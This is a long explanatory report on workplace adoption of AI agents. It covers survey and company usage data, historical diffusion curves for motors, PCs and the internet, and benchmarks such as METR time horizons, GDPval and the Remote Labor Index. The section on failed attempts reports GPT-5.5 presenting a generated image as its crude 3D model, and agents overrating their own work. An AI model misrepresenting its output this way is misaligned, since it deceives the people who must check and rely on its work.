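None of these surveys measures the use of agents in the sense that matters here. The Real-Time Population Survey gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples of generative AI, and the Census Bureau counts customer service chatbots as "virtual agents". Researchers have turned to the companies that sell agents to learn how many people use them.

OpenAI's agent Codex has spread much further among people with employer accounts than among those with personal accounts. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of people who used ChatGPT or Codex through an employer's account in the 28 days to mid-June 2026 had used Codex. The total number of weekly Codex users had grown more than fivefold since January.

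The result also depends on whether the measure gives equal weight to each worker or to each unit of text. For the average legal worker with an employer's account, Codex produced 1.9% of their AI text. But it produced 17.6% of all AI text generated by legal workers, because the few who used it did so heavily. For engineers, the figures were 26.8% and 88.3%. The same study could therefore be cited for a headline saying that agents now do most of engineers' AI work and for one saying that the average engineer still does most of their AI work in a chatbot.

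Records can also capture changes that a quarterly survey would miss. Among OpenAI's own staff in functions such as law and recruiting, the share of AI text that came from Codex was close to zero in January 2026. It reached about 20% in early April, then rose to 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and know the product well, so most offices will take longer to switch, even if they are willing. In the outside organisations, two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once during the week the researchers examined.

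A second OpenAI study, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that large organisations buy for their staff. It found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. The amount grew roughly fourfold at organisations that already had it in June 2025, so about half the total increase came from existing customers using it more.

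They also looked at 1,764 organisations six months after each adopted the product. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives. Nearly all of the text came from ChatGPT rather than Codex, so the sevenfold growth is not evidence about agents.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) uses evidence that doesn't depend on one seller. It draws on "skill" files collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These files are written instructions for how an agent should do a particular kind of task. Writing one is a stronger sign of adoption than trying a chatbot once, because the writer has planned for the agent to do the task repeatedly.

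They started with 3.8 million files and removed duplicates and any files that they could not retrieve, that were too short or that had nothing to do with work. They then compared the remaining 888,000 or so with nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks and scored 748 occupations by how closely the wording matched. The scores tracked ratings of what AI can technically do more closely than records of chatbot use. Better-paid occupations scored higher among those that need a bachelor's degree or less, but lower among those that need a master's degree or more.

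One measure ranks occupations by the tasks that people have written agent instructions for, but it doesn't show who wrote the instructions. A programmer who publishes instructions for reviewing contracts raises the score for lawyers, even if no lawyer ever uses them. The scores also have no natural scale, so they cannot give the percentage of lawyers who use agents.

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's model, Claude, into O\*NET tasks. In its 2025 study, Anthropic estimated that about 4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, repeated the analysis with public ChatGPT conversations, many of them with older models, and got 0.4%. They had fewer conversations and had to adjust the threshold for counting a task, so the tenfold difference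 is weak evidence about actual use. Both studies found little use in legal services compared with other white-collar fields.

Sorting conversations by occupation is hard because the company sees the text but usually not the user's job. Somebody who asks for help editing a report could be a surveyor, a nurse or an editor. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. They also compared task rankings from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with those from their own survey, and no two of the four rankings had a correlation above 0.4. The survey is more reliable for comparing occupations because it asks people what their job is.

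Company records have clear advantages for other questions. They don't depend on memory, and they show how long an agent ran, which tools it used and how its use changed from week to week. People can't hide their use, as some do in surveys. But the records leave out everyone who uses no AI, and OpenAI cannot see what its customers do with a rival's agent. The records also don't show whether anybody used the agent's work.

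### One claim under each measure

Suppose someone claims in December 2026 that "most knowledge workers use AI agents". The table applies each measure to the claim.

The Codex figure comes closest to measuring what the claim is about, and by that measure the claim was clearly false in June. Use was growing fast, and people at those organisations may also have used other companies' agents, so the share using agents could be much higher by December. But the figure is a share of people who already use AI, and in late 2025 only about 62% of workers in professional services did. If that percentage has not changed much, about four in five of those AI users would have to use an agent for the claim to be true, which is very unlikely unless "agent" includes any chatbot that can search the web.

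| Measure | Latest figure | Is it "most"? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks (BTOS) | 25.0%, November 2026 | No | Counts firms, and any AI |
| Businesses that pay for AI (Ramp) | Over 50%, September 2026 | Yes | Counts purchases by one company's customers |
| Workforce at firms that use any AI (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | 78%, November 2025 | Yes | Includes robots, and workers who use no AI |
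| Workforce at firms that use language models (same survey) | 54%, November 2025 | Yes, barely | Includes workers who use no AI |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Real-Time Population Survey) | 40.5%, August 2026 | No | Covers all workers, and counts chatbots |
| The same, in professional services only | 62%, November 2025 | Yes | Counts chatbots and occasional use |
| Workers who use AI daily (Gallup) | 13%, early 2026 | No | Covers all workers, and any AI |
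| Work hours assisted by generative AI (Real-Time Population Survey) | 5.3%, August 2026 | No | Measures hours, not people |
| Users with an employer's OpenAI account who used Codex in 28 days | 17.3%, June 2026 | No | Leaves out non-users and rival agents |
| Agent instructions on GitHub that match an occupation's tasks | No percentage | Cannot say | Does not show who uses them |

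## How fast earlier technologies spread

To judge a prediction about the coming year, a forecaster needs to know how much adoption can change in twelve months. If 40% to 45% of American workers now use generative AI for their jobs, 50% by the end of 2027 sounds plausible and 90% does not. Forecasters can check that impression against how fast earlier technologies spread, but the base rate they get depends on which technologies they pick, what starting date they use and what the researchers counted.

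### The S-shaped curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of adoption over time looks like a stretched S. Economists call this a diffusion curve. One explanation is that people take up a technology when they see others using it. Adoption grows fastest in the middle because early on there are few users to learn from, and towards the end there are few people left to persuade.

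The logistic curve is the simplest formula with this shape:

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *p* is the share of people who have adopted the technology by time *t*, *t*₀ is the date when half of them have adopted it, and *k* sets how fast adoption spreads. "Exp" means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of users for each non-user. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor, exp(*k*), every year. At 10% adoption the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/*k* years. Growth is fastest at the halfway point, where adoption rises at a rate of *k*/4 a year. A technology with a *k* of 0.4 therefore takes 11 years to go from 10% to 90%, and never gains more than 10 percentage points in a year.

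### A forecast from two readings

In the Real-Time Population Survey, 31.0% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2024, and 40.7% did a year later. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve can get a forecast from these two figures in four steps:

1. Convert the shares to odds: 31.0/69.0 is 0.449, and 40.7/59.3 is 0.686.
2. Divide the second by the first, which gives 1.53. The natural logarithm of 1.53 is about 0.42, so *k* is 0.42 a year.
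3. Multiply the latest odds by 1.53 again. The result is 1.05, which means that about 51% of workers would use generative AI in November 2026.
4. Divide 4.4 by *k*. Going from 10% to 90% would take a little over ten years.

The curve matched the survey well for six months. In May 2026 the curve was at 46%, and the survey found 45.2%. By August the curve had risen to 49%, but the survey share had fallen to 40.5%, and nobody has explained the drop. To reach 51% in November, the share would have to rise by nearly 11 points in three months. Its largest rise between two quarterly surveys so far is 3.4 points.

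Two readings are too few for this forecast, because the choice of months can greatly change the result. In the quarterly figures from Bick and colleagues, the share was 33.3% in August 2024 and 37.4% in August 2025, which gives a *k* of 0.18 and a spread time of about 25 years. November 2024 is the lowest point in the series, so a curve that starts there will look steep.

Each survey round reaches roughly 3,500 workers, so sampling error alone could put *k* between about 0.33 and 0.52. Adoption would then take between 8 and 14 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

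The curve is also wrong about earlier years. It implies that 10% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs in the summer of 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of workers using it for their jobs rose from almost zero in November 2022 to a third by August 2024, much faster than the curve implies. Growth then slowed before anyone had two years of data.

The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. Many roofers and cleaners may never use generative AI for their jobs. If the ceiling is 60% of workers instead of 100%, the same two readings give a forecast of 48% for November 2026, only three points lower. By November 2030, the two curves are 26 points apart, at 59% and 85%. A forecaster could not tell from the first two readings which curve was right.

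It would be better to fit a logistic curve to all nine readings, from August 2024 to August 2026. That curve has a *k* of about 0.28, reaches 46% in November 2026, and takes about 16 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The forecast may still be too high, but it depends much less on one odd month.

### Electric motors in factories

The best-known precedent for slow adoption is the electric motor. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economist Paul David used it to explain why computers had not yet made the economy noticeably more productive. By the turn of the twentieth century, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s account of David's work, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

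*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains why factories took so long to electrify. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop every machine in the room.

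Factories probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883. At first, most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. A distant dam could now supply the power, but work on the factory floor went on as before. Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually gave each machine one. Only then could a factory drop the long shafts and arrange its machines to suit the work.

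Steam engines still provided about 80% of factory power in 1900. Electricity had become the main source by 1920, and electric motors provided 78% of factory power by 1929. Productivity gains also came late. According to Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour rose 12% between 1909 and 1919, then 72% over the next ten years. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new way of running factories that electric power had made possible.

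A forecaster using the early figures could have predicted the switch to electricity far too soon. In 1889, electric motors accounted for a little over 15,000 of the 5.8 million horsepower in factories, or about 0.3%. A logistic curve through that point and 5% in 1899 has a *k* of 0.3 and reaches 50% by about 1909. Electricity actually became the main source of power roughly a decade later.

This is partly because motors spread first where they were most useful. Printers and textile makers wanted clean, steady power, and printing and publishing had over a quarter of all motor capacity in 1889. Small workshops could also save money by switching, because small steam engines wasted a lot of energy. In large plants, steam remained cheaper for years. AI agents have likewise spread first among programmers, whose work suits them unusually well, so this early growth may be a poor guide to how fast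 agents will spread in other office work.

### Personal computers and the internet

Personal computers and the internet are closer precedents, since they changed office work and researchers counted their users much as they now count users of generative AI. In 1984, the US government began asking people, with slight variations, "Do you use a computer for your job?" Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) modelled their question on it in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* so that they could compare generative AI with computers.

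The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) measures how fast three technologies spread after the first mass-market product came out: the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. After two years, about 40% of adults used generative AI at home or at work. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level, and PCs took about 12.

The gap was much smaller at work. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, 25% of workers used a computer for their jobs. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, 27% used generative AI for theirs. Most of generative AI's lead came from use outside work, where 34% of people used generative AI, compared with 5% for PCs. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine to use a PC at home, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

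The researchers later revised their 2024 figures upwards, raising the share using generative AI at work in August 2024 from 28.1% to 33.3%. In 2024 they said adoption at work was as fast as the PC's, but the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* says it was faster. Anyone who compares the old figure for August 2024 with a recent one will count the revision as growth.

PCs and generative AI also reached different people first. In 1984, women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to use a computer at work, mainly because so many secretaries had one. In 2024, men were 7.5 points more likely than women to use generative AI. Administrative staff were among the first to use PCs but have lagged behind other workers in using generative AI, so the PC may be a misleading precedent for the jobs that many forecasters expect agents to change.

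Extrapolating from the steep part of an adoption curve can overestimate later growth, as it would have for the internet. Internet adoption rose from 20% in 1997 to 60% in 2002. A logistic curve through those points reaches 90% in 2007, but actual adoption was only 75% in 2015 and didn't reach 90% until about 2021.

### The largest change in a year

The most useful historical number for judging a prediction about the next twelve months is the largest rise in a single year. Few of the older sources are detailed enough to provide it. Censuses counted factory power only every few years, and the survey of computer users had gaps of two to five years. The average annual rise over such a gap gives a minimum for the largest one-year rise, because at least one year must have matched or exceeded the average.

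The table uses the longest gap available for home lighting. It starts at David's figure of 3% and ends in 1940, when 78.7% of homes had electric light, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

| Technology and measure | Figures | Years from 10% to 90% on a logistic curve | Fastest rise on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of factory power | Under 5% around 1900, 78% in 1929 | About 30 | 2.5 points a year, averaged over 29 years |
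| Electric light, share of homes | 3% around 1900, 79% in 1940 | 37 | 1.9 points a year, averaged over 40 years |
| Personal computers, share of adults | 20% in 1984, 70% in 2003 | 37 | About 3 points a year, 1993 to 2001 |
| Internet, share of all people | 20% in 1997, 60% in 2002 | 12 (the real figure was about 25) | 8 points a year, 1997 to 2002 |
| Generative AI, share of workers using it for their jobs | Nine readings, August 2024 to August 2026 | 16 | 10.7 points, early 2025 to early 2026 |

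Electricity spread faster than average in some years. If adoption of electric motors had followed a smooth logistic curve, it would have risen by about 3.6 percentage points in its fastest year.

Generative AI must also have had a faster year than the one in the table. Use at work rose by about 33 points in the 21 months before the August 2024 survey, so it must have risen by at least 16 points in some twelve-month period. At that time, anyone curious could try a new product for free. Adoption of agents could rise as quickly if they become as easy to try, but that might add few hours of use.

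### Starting dates and reference classes

The measured speed of a technology's spread depends on the starting year. Bick and colleagues chose 1981 for the PC, but they note that the Apple II and two other popular computers had gone on sale in 1977. Counting from 1977, PCs took 16 years to reach 40% of adults instead of 12. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the era of information technology from 1971, and counting from then would make it 22 years.

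Jovanovic and Rousseau date the era of electrification from 1894, 11 years after the first electrically driven factory machine that Devine records. Using this dating, they concluded that electricity had spread faster than information technology, and more evenly across industries. Their finding is evidence against the common belief that each new technology spreads faster than the last.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found support for that belief in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. The two findings are compatible because Comin and Hobijn measured how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, while Jovanovic and Rousseau studied its spread within one. Americans could use ChatGPT on the day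 of its release, so a short arrival lag is little help in predicting how fast American offices will change.

For agents, ChatGPT's release is probably the wrong starting date. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, and the fivefold growth in weekly users that Johnston and colleagues found in early 2026 came as the company launched new apps and opened Codex to users without a paid plan. Another fivefold rise would take the share of people with an employer's OpenAI account who use Codex from 17.3% to 87% within five months. If the odds rose fivefold instead, as on a logistic curve, the share would reach 51%. Either figure would be a bad forecast for an ordinary office, for the same reason that 1909 was a bad forecast for motors.

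The choice of comparable cases, which forecasters call the reference class, matters at least as much. Suppose someone predicts that more than half of American workers will use generative AI for their jobs by the end of 2027. The share was 40.5% in August 2026, so it would have to rise by about 10 points in 16 months. At the PC's fastest recorded pace, it would reach 45% and the prediction would fail. The prediction would barely succeed at the internet's pace, which would bring the share to 51%, and would succeed comfortably at generative AI's own best pace since 2024, which would bring it to 55%.

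There is no rule for choosing which technology to compare AI agents with. PCs are a good comparison for the kind of work involved, but they cost far more to adopt. The internet cost less, but its adoption figures include personal use, such as teenagers chatting at home. Generative AI is the closest match but has the shortest record. A careful forecaster would use all three, giving the most weight to generative AI for a one-year forecast and relying more on PCs and the internet for a ten-year forecast.

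A narrower group can also adopt a technology much faster than the whole workforce. In a separate series for managers, Bick and colleagues found that AI use at work rose from 49.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 71.9% a year later. The exact size of the increase is doubtful, because the survey covers far fewer managers than workers overall and more than half of the rise came in a single quarter. But a prediction about managers needs a different base rate from one about all workers.

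A forecaster could also cite evidence of either a boom or a stall in AI use, depending on the measure. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Those figures come from a poll by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, and they include personal use. Over roughly the same months, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI fell.

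### Can an office change faster than a factory?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the slow precedents still apply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, however quickly the models improve. They cite electrification as an example, since factory owners had to rethink their buildings and ways of working before they benefited from electric motors. They also discount the comparison with PCs, because trying a chatbot costs almost nothing and most people who had tried one used it for very little of their working time.

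The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but as a group they expected economic growth to stay close to its historical trend. Some noted that the productivity gains from electricity, cars and PCs came decades after those technologies spread.

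One reason to expect AI agents to spread faster is that they cost less to adopt. A factory owner who wanted to rearrange the machines needed new motors, new wiring and perhaps a new building. An office already has computers and an internet connection, and its staff can start using a better model on the day it comes out. Reorganising the work takes effort, because permissions, instructions and checks have to change, but it requires no construction. Bick and colleagues suggest that low costs may let generative AI spread more quickly, though they add that low adoption costs may also mean smaller benefits. Workers can also start without waiting for their employer. Aaron Levie of Box told an interviewer that this happened with his company's online storage in the early 2010s, when frustrated employees signed up and brought it into their firms.

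The wholesale company's accountant shows the limits of this argument. Her agent needed no building work, but getting permission to use it and learning to trust it took months, and neither would have gone faster if the software had been free.

Johnston and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for rapid change, but also stress the obstacles to it. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the AI text that OpenAI's own staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63.3% for users at other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. If only model quality mattered, people with access to the same model should use it in similar ways. Johnston and colleagues attribute the differences to context, such as whether the agent can reach the relevant files, what managers expect, how skilled the staff are, and whether someone is available to review the work. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar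 argument.

The rapid switch to Codex among OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff shows that an organisation can change in months, at least with training and unlimited use. For ordinary firms, the evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor, because many workers have tried generative AI but few use it for much of the day. However, that evidence covers only a year or so of capable agents, and visiting factories in 1885 would likewise have taught people little about how electricity would eventually change them.

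Hours of use would be more informative than adoption figures, which will not settle the dispute because both sides accept that people try new software quickly. If the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 5.3% to more than 10% by the end of 2027, it would be hard to maintain that organisations were slowing its spread to the pace of earlier technologies. A share of 6% or 7% would fit that view well.

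Another test is whether other organisations catch up with OpenAI. If firms that adopted Codex in early 2026 use it for most of their AI work in law, finance and administration by 2028, the obstacles were temporary. If they still lag far behind despite having the same models, the obstacles lie in the firms themselves.

New firms could provide the clearest evidence of how hard it is to reorganise office work around agents. By the late 1890s, manufacturers were designing new plants around electric power, but some older plants kept using motors to turn their line shafts until the 1960s. A firm founded in 2026 can design its work around agents from the start. If such firms use agents for far more of their work than older competitors of the same size, and the older firms do not catch up within a few years, then reorganising an existing office is harder than it looks, even though it requires no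 physical rebuilding.

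## Why an AI that can do a task may not yet do the job

By late 2026, the best agents could finish programming tasks that would take a person about a working week, yet American workers used generative AI in only about 5% of their working hours. Part of this gap exists because organisations move slowly. Some of the rest exists because test tasks come with clear instructions and a definite end, which much of a job lacks.

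### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

The most widely quoted measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

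METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
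4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon equals *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*b*. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a *b* of 0.85, for example, it is a little over three hours.

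That is close to a real result. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Less than three weeks earlier, the best figure had been 1.5 hours.

Many employers would want better than 80%, since a payroll clerk with that success rate would get one payslip in five wrong. On the same example curve, the 99% horizon is about four minutes, though that figure is only a rough illustration. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

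A model with a 50% success rate may be reliable on some tasks. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks that were about as long as its 50% horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could safely hand those over.

### When the tasks run out

Time horizon estimates become much less certain as models approach the limit of the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had only 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR had so few tasks left that the model could not do that it had little evidence of where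 the model's limit lay.

In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its set from 14 to 31. But in March, METR (2026) noted that it still had no task longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often left an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set.

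Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked, but the best models had passed that easier range well before 2026, so the objection does not apply to the latest gains.

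METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, after adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year, so it grew less than fourfold each year.

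The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is harder for a decision whose merits emerge months later.

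### From 83% to 16%

Another test, OpenAI's GDPval, covers a wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work on each task with another professional's. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well or better in about 47% of comparisons, which the Windfall Trust discusses in *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*. OpenAI reported 83% for its own GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but did not list a GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

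The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in 2025. The highest score since then is 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, as the Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

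| | Time horizon | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity | Professional tasks from 44 occupations | Freelance projects, such as animation, architecture and data analysis |
| Instructions | Complete | Detailed | The client's own brief |
| Test of success | Mostly an automatic check | Experts compare it with a professional's work | Reviewers decide whether a client would accept it |
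| Latest result | About a working week at 50% (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, 2026) |

GPT-5.2 scored about 71% on GDPval by OpenAI's count but 2.5% at best on the Remote Labor Index, so testing different models doesn't fully explain the gap between the two. The index includes a lot of visual work, which agents are weak at. One project asked for a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover. GDPval's instructions are also more detailed, so the agent has fewer decisions to make about what the client wants.

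Task length affects an agent's success much less than METR's approach would suggest. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some work that would take a person hours, including coding and digital art, but they could not transcribe music or try out a video game, which skilled people do quickly. A time horizon measured on programming tasks therefore cannot be applied to office work in general.

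The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models improved. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, whereas Fable 5 had $150, better software around it and a second agent to criticise its work. An employer could buy all of those too, though. With only 240 projects, chance could move the score by four or five points either way.

For predictions about accountants and lawyers, GDPval is the more relevant of the two tests because its subject matter is closer to their work, but it overstates how much of that work they could hand over to AI. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, and concludes that even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

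Epoch AI has since tried agents on its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, as of November, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Although a small research organisation is hardly a typical office, these were among the best models available, and the tasks were work that someone there needed done.

### Twenty steps in a row

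Most office tasks have many steps, so small failure rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of getting through 20 steps is 0.95 to the power 20, or 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. To complete the whole task 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

Somerstep and colleagues tested an agent on simulated tasks from nine occupations. It usually followed the right overall procedure, scoring 4.08 out of 5 on average, but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. One AI model simulated the tools and another judged the results, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

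The 36% chance of finishing the task holds only if nobody notices a mistake in time to fix it. If the agent caught and corrected four out of five of its own mistakes, its effective success rate per step would rise from 95% to 99%, and its chance of finishing the task would rise from 36% to 82%. Better error recovery can therefore make an agent that usually fails succeed most of the time, even if the individual steps get no easier.

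Developers are working on this problem. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and got better results by having a separate agent inspect it and send it back for revision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can keep notes during long jobs and search its earlier work, while previous models relied on summaries that lost details. Neither method helps much with tasks like the third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

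### The part that stays slow

Suppose that AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster and leaves the other 20% as it was. The job as a whole does not become eight or ten times faster. For a worker with a 160-hour month, the calculation is:

- The 128 hours that AI speeds up shrink to 12.8.
- The other 32 hours stay the same.
- The month's work now takes 44.8 hours, which makes it about 3.6 times faster.

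In general, if AI does a share *f* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster, where *f* is a share of the hours rather than of the number of tasks. This is Amdahl's law. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the job would become only five times faster, because the other 32 hours of work would remain.

Checking reduces the gain further. If the worker spends a quarter of the original time checking what AI produced, that adds 32 hours and brings the month's work to 76.8 hours, so the job gets done only about twice as fast. A better model reduces checking time mainly if people trust it enough to check less.

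The calculation also leaves out time spent waiting. The accountant at the wholesale company cannot close the month's books until the warehouse sends its stock count. If the count arrives on Thursday, an agent that matched the bank entries on Monday has saved her some work, but she still can't close the books any sooner.

Large projects may be easier to speed up than this suggests. Cotra notes that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project often splits into pieces that people can do at once. If agents can reliably do two-week tasks, teams of them might handle projects of almost any length. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding all of it, but thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. It would help less with jobs made up of short tasks for many different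 people, as much administrative work is.

### What a failed attempt costs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents succeed at its own researchers' work. In October 2026, the agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

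Whether such an agent saves time depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the person has to do the whole task themselves if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, the task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours on average, or about 2 hours 7 minutes, which saves 29% of the time. At 79% the saving is 62%, and at 25% it is only 8%. If briefing and checking took an hour, the serving code would take longer with the agent than without it.

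These sums ignore what the agent costs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Few firms would spend that much on a bookkeeper. On the other hand, a failed attempt often produces something useful, so the person may not have to start from scratch.

The sums also depend on the person being able to tell good work from bad in half an hour, which can be hard. For a Remote Labor Index project that included a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that supposedly showed its 3D model. The 3D model was actually crude and misshapen, but a reviewer would have had to open it to find out.

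The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers about older models. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed only 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but a firm that relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

### Context, access and liability

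METR compares its test conditions to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who starts with little or no background knowledge. An employee who has worked at a wholesaler for ten years might know that one customer always pays two invoices together and that another always changes its orders after calling them final. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do the work that employee does in eight hours, because much of what the employee needs to know isn't written down.

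Better models can reduce this disadvantage by asking questions. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps itself, asks when the answer could change the result, and continues with other work while it waits. The model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for the previous model. These are OpenAI's claims about a product it sells, but more than doubling the score in one generation suggests that such obstacles may not last long.

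Access depends on people as well as software. A model that can operate a computer through its screen, as Astra can, no longer needs a special connection to every program, but it still needs a login. OpenAI turned Astra off by default for large organisations, so an administrator at each one had to decide to allow it.

Liability will probably change most slowly. If an agent leaves income off a tax return, the tax office will penalize the taxpayer, who may try to recover the money from the accountant, but neither can make the agent pay. A more accurate model makes such mistakes rarer and so cheaper to insure against. But someone has to accept responsibility for those that remain, and that person will usually want to check the work first.

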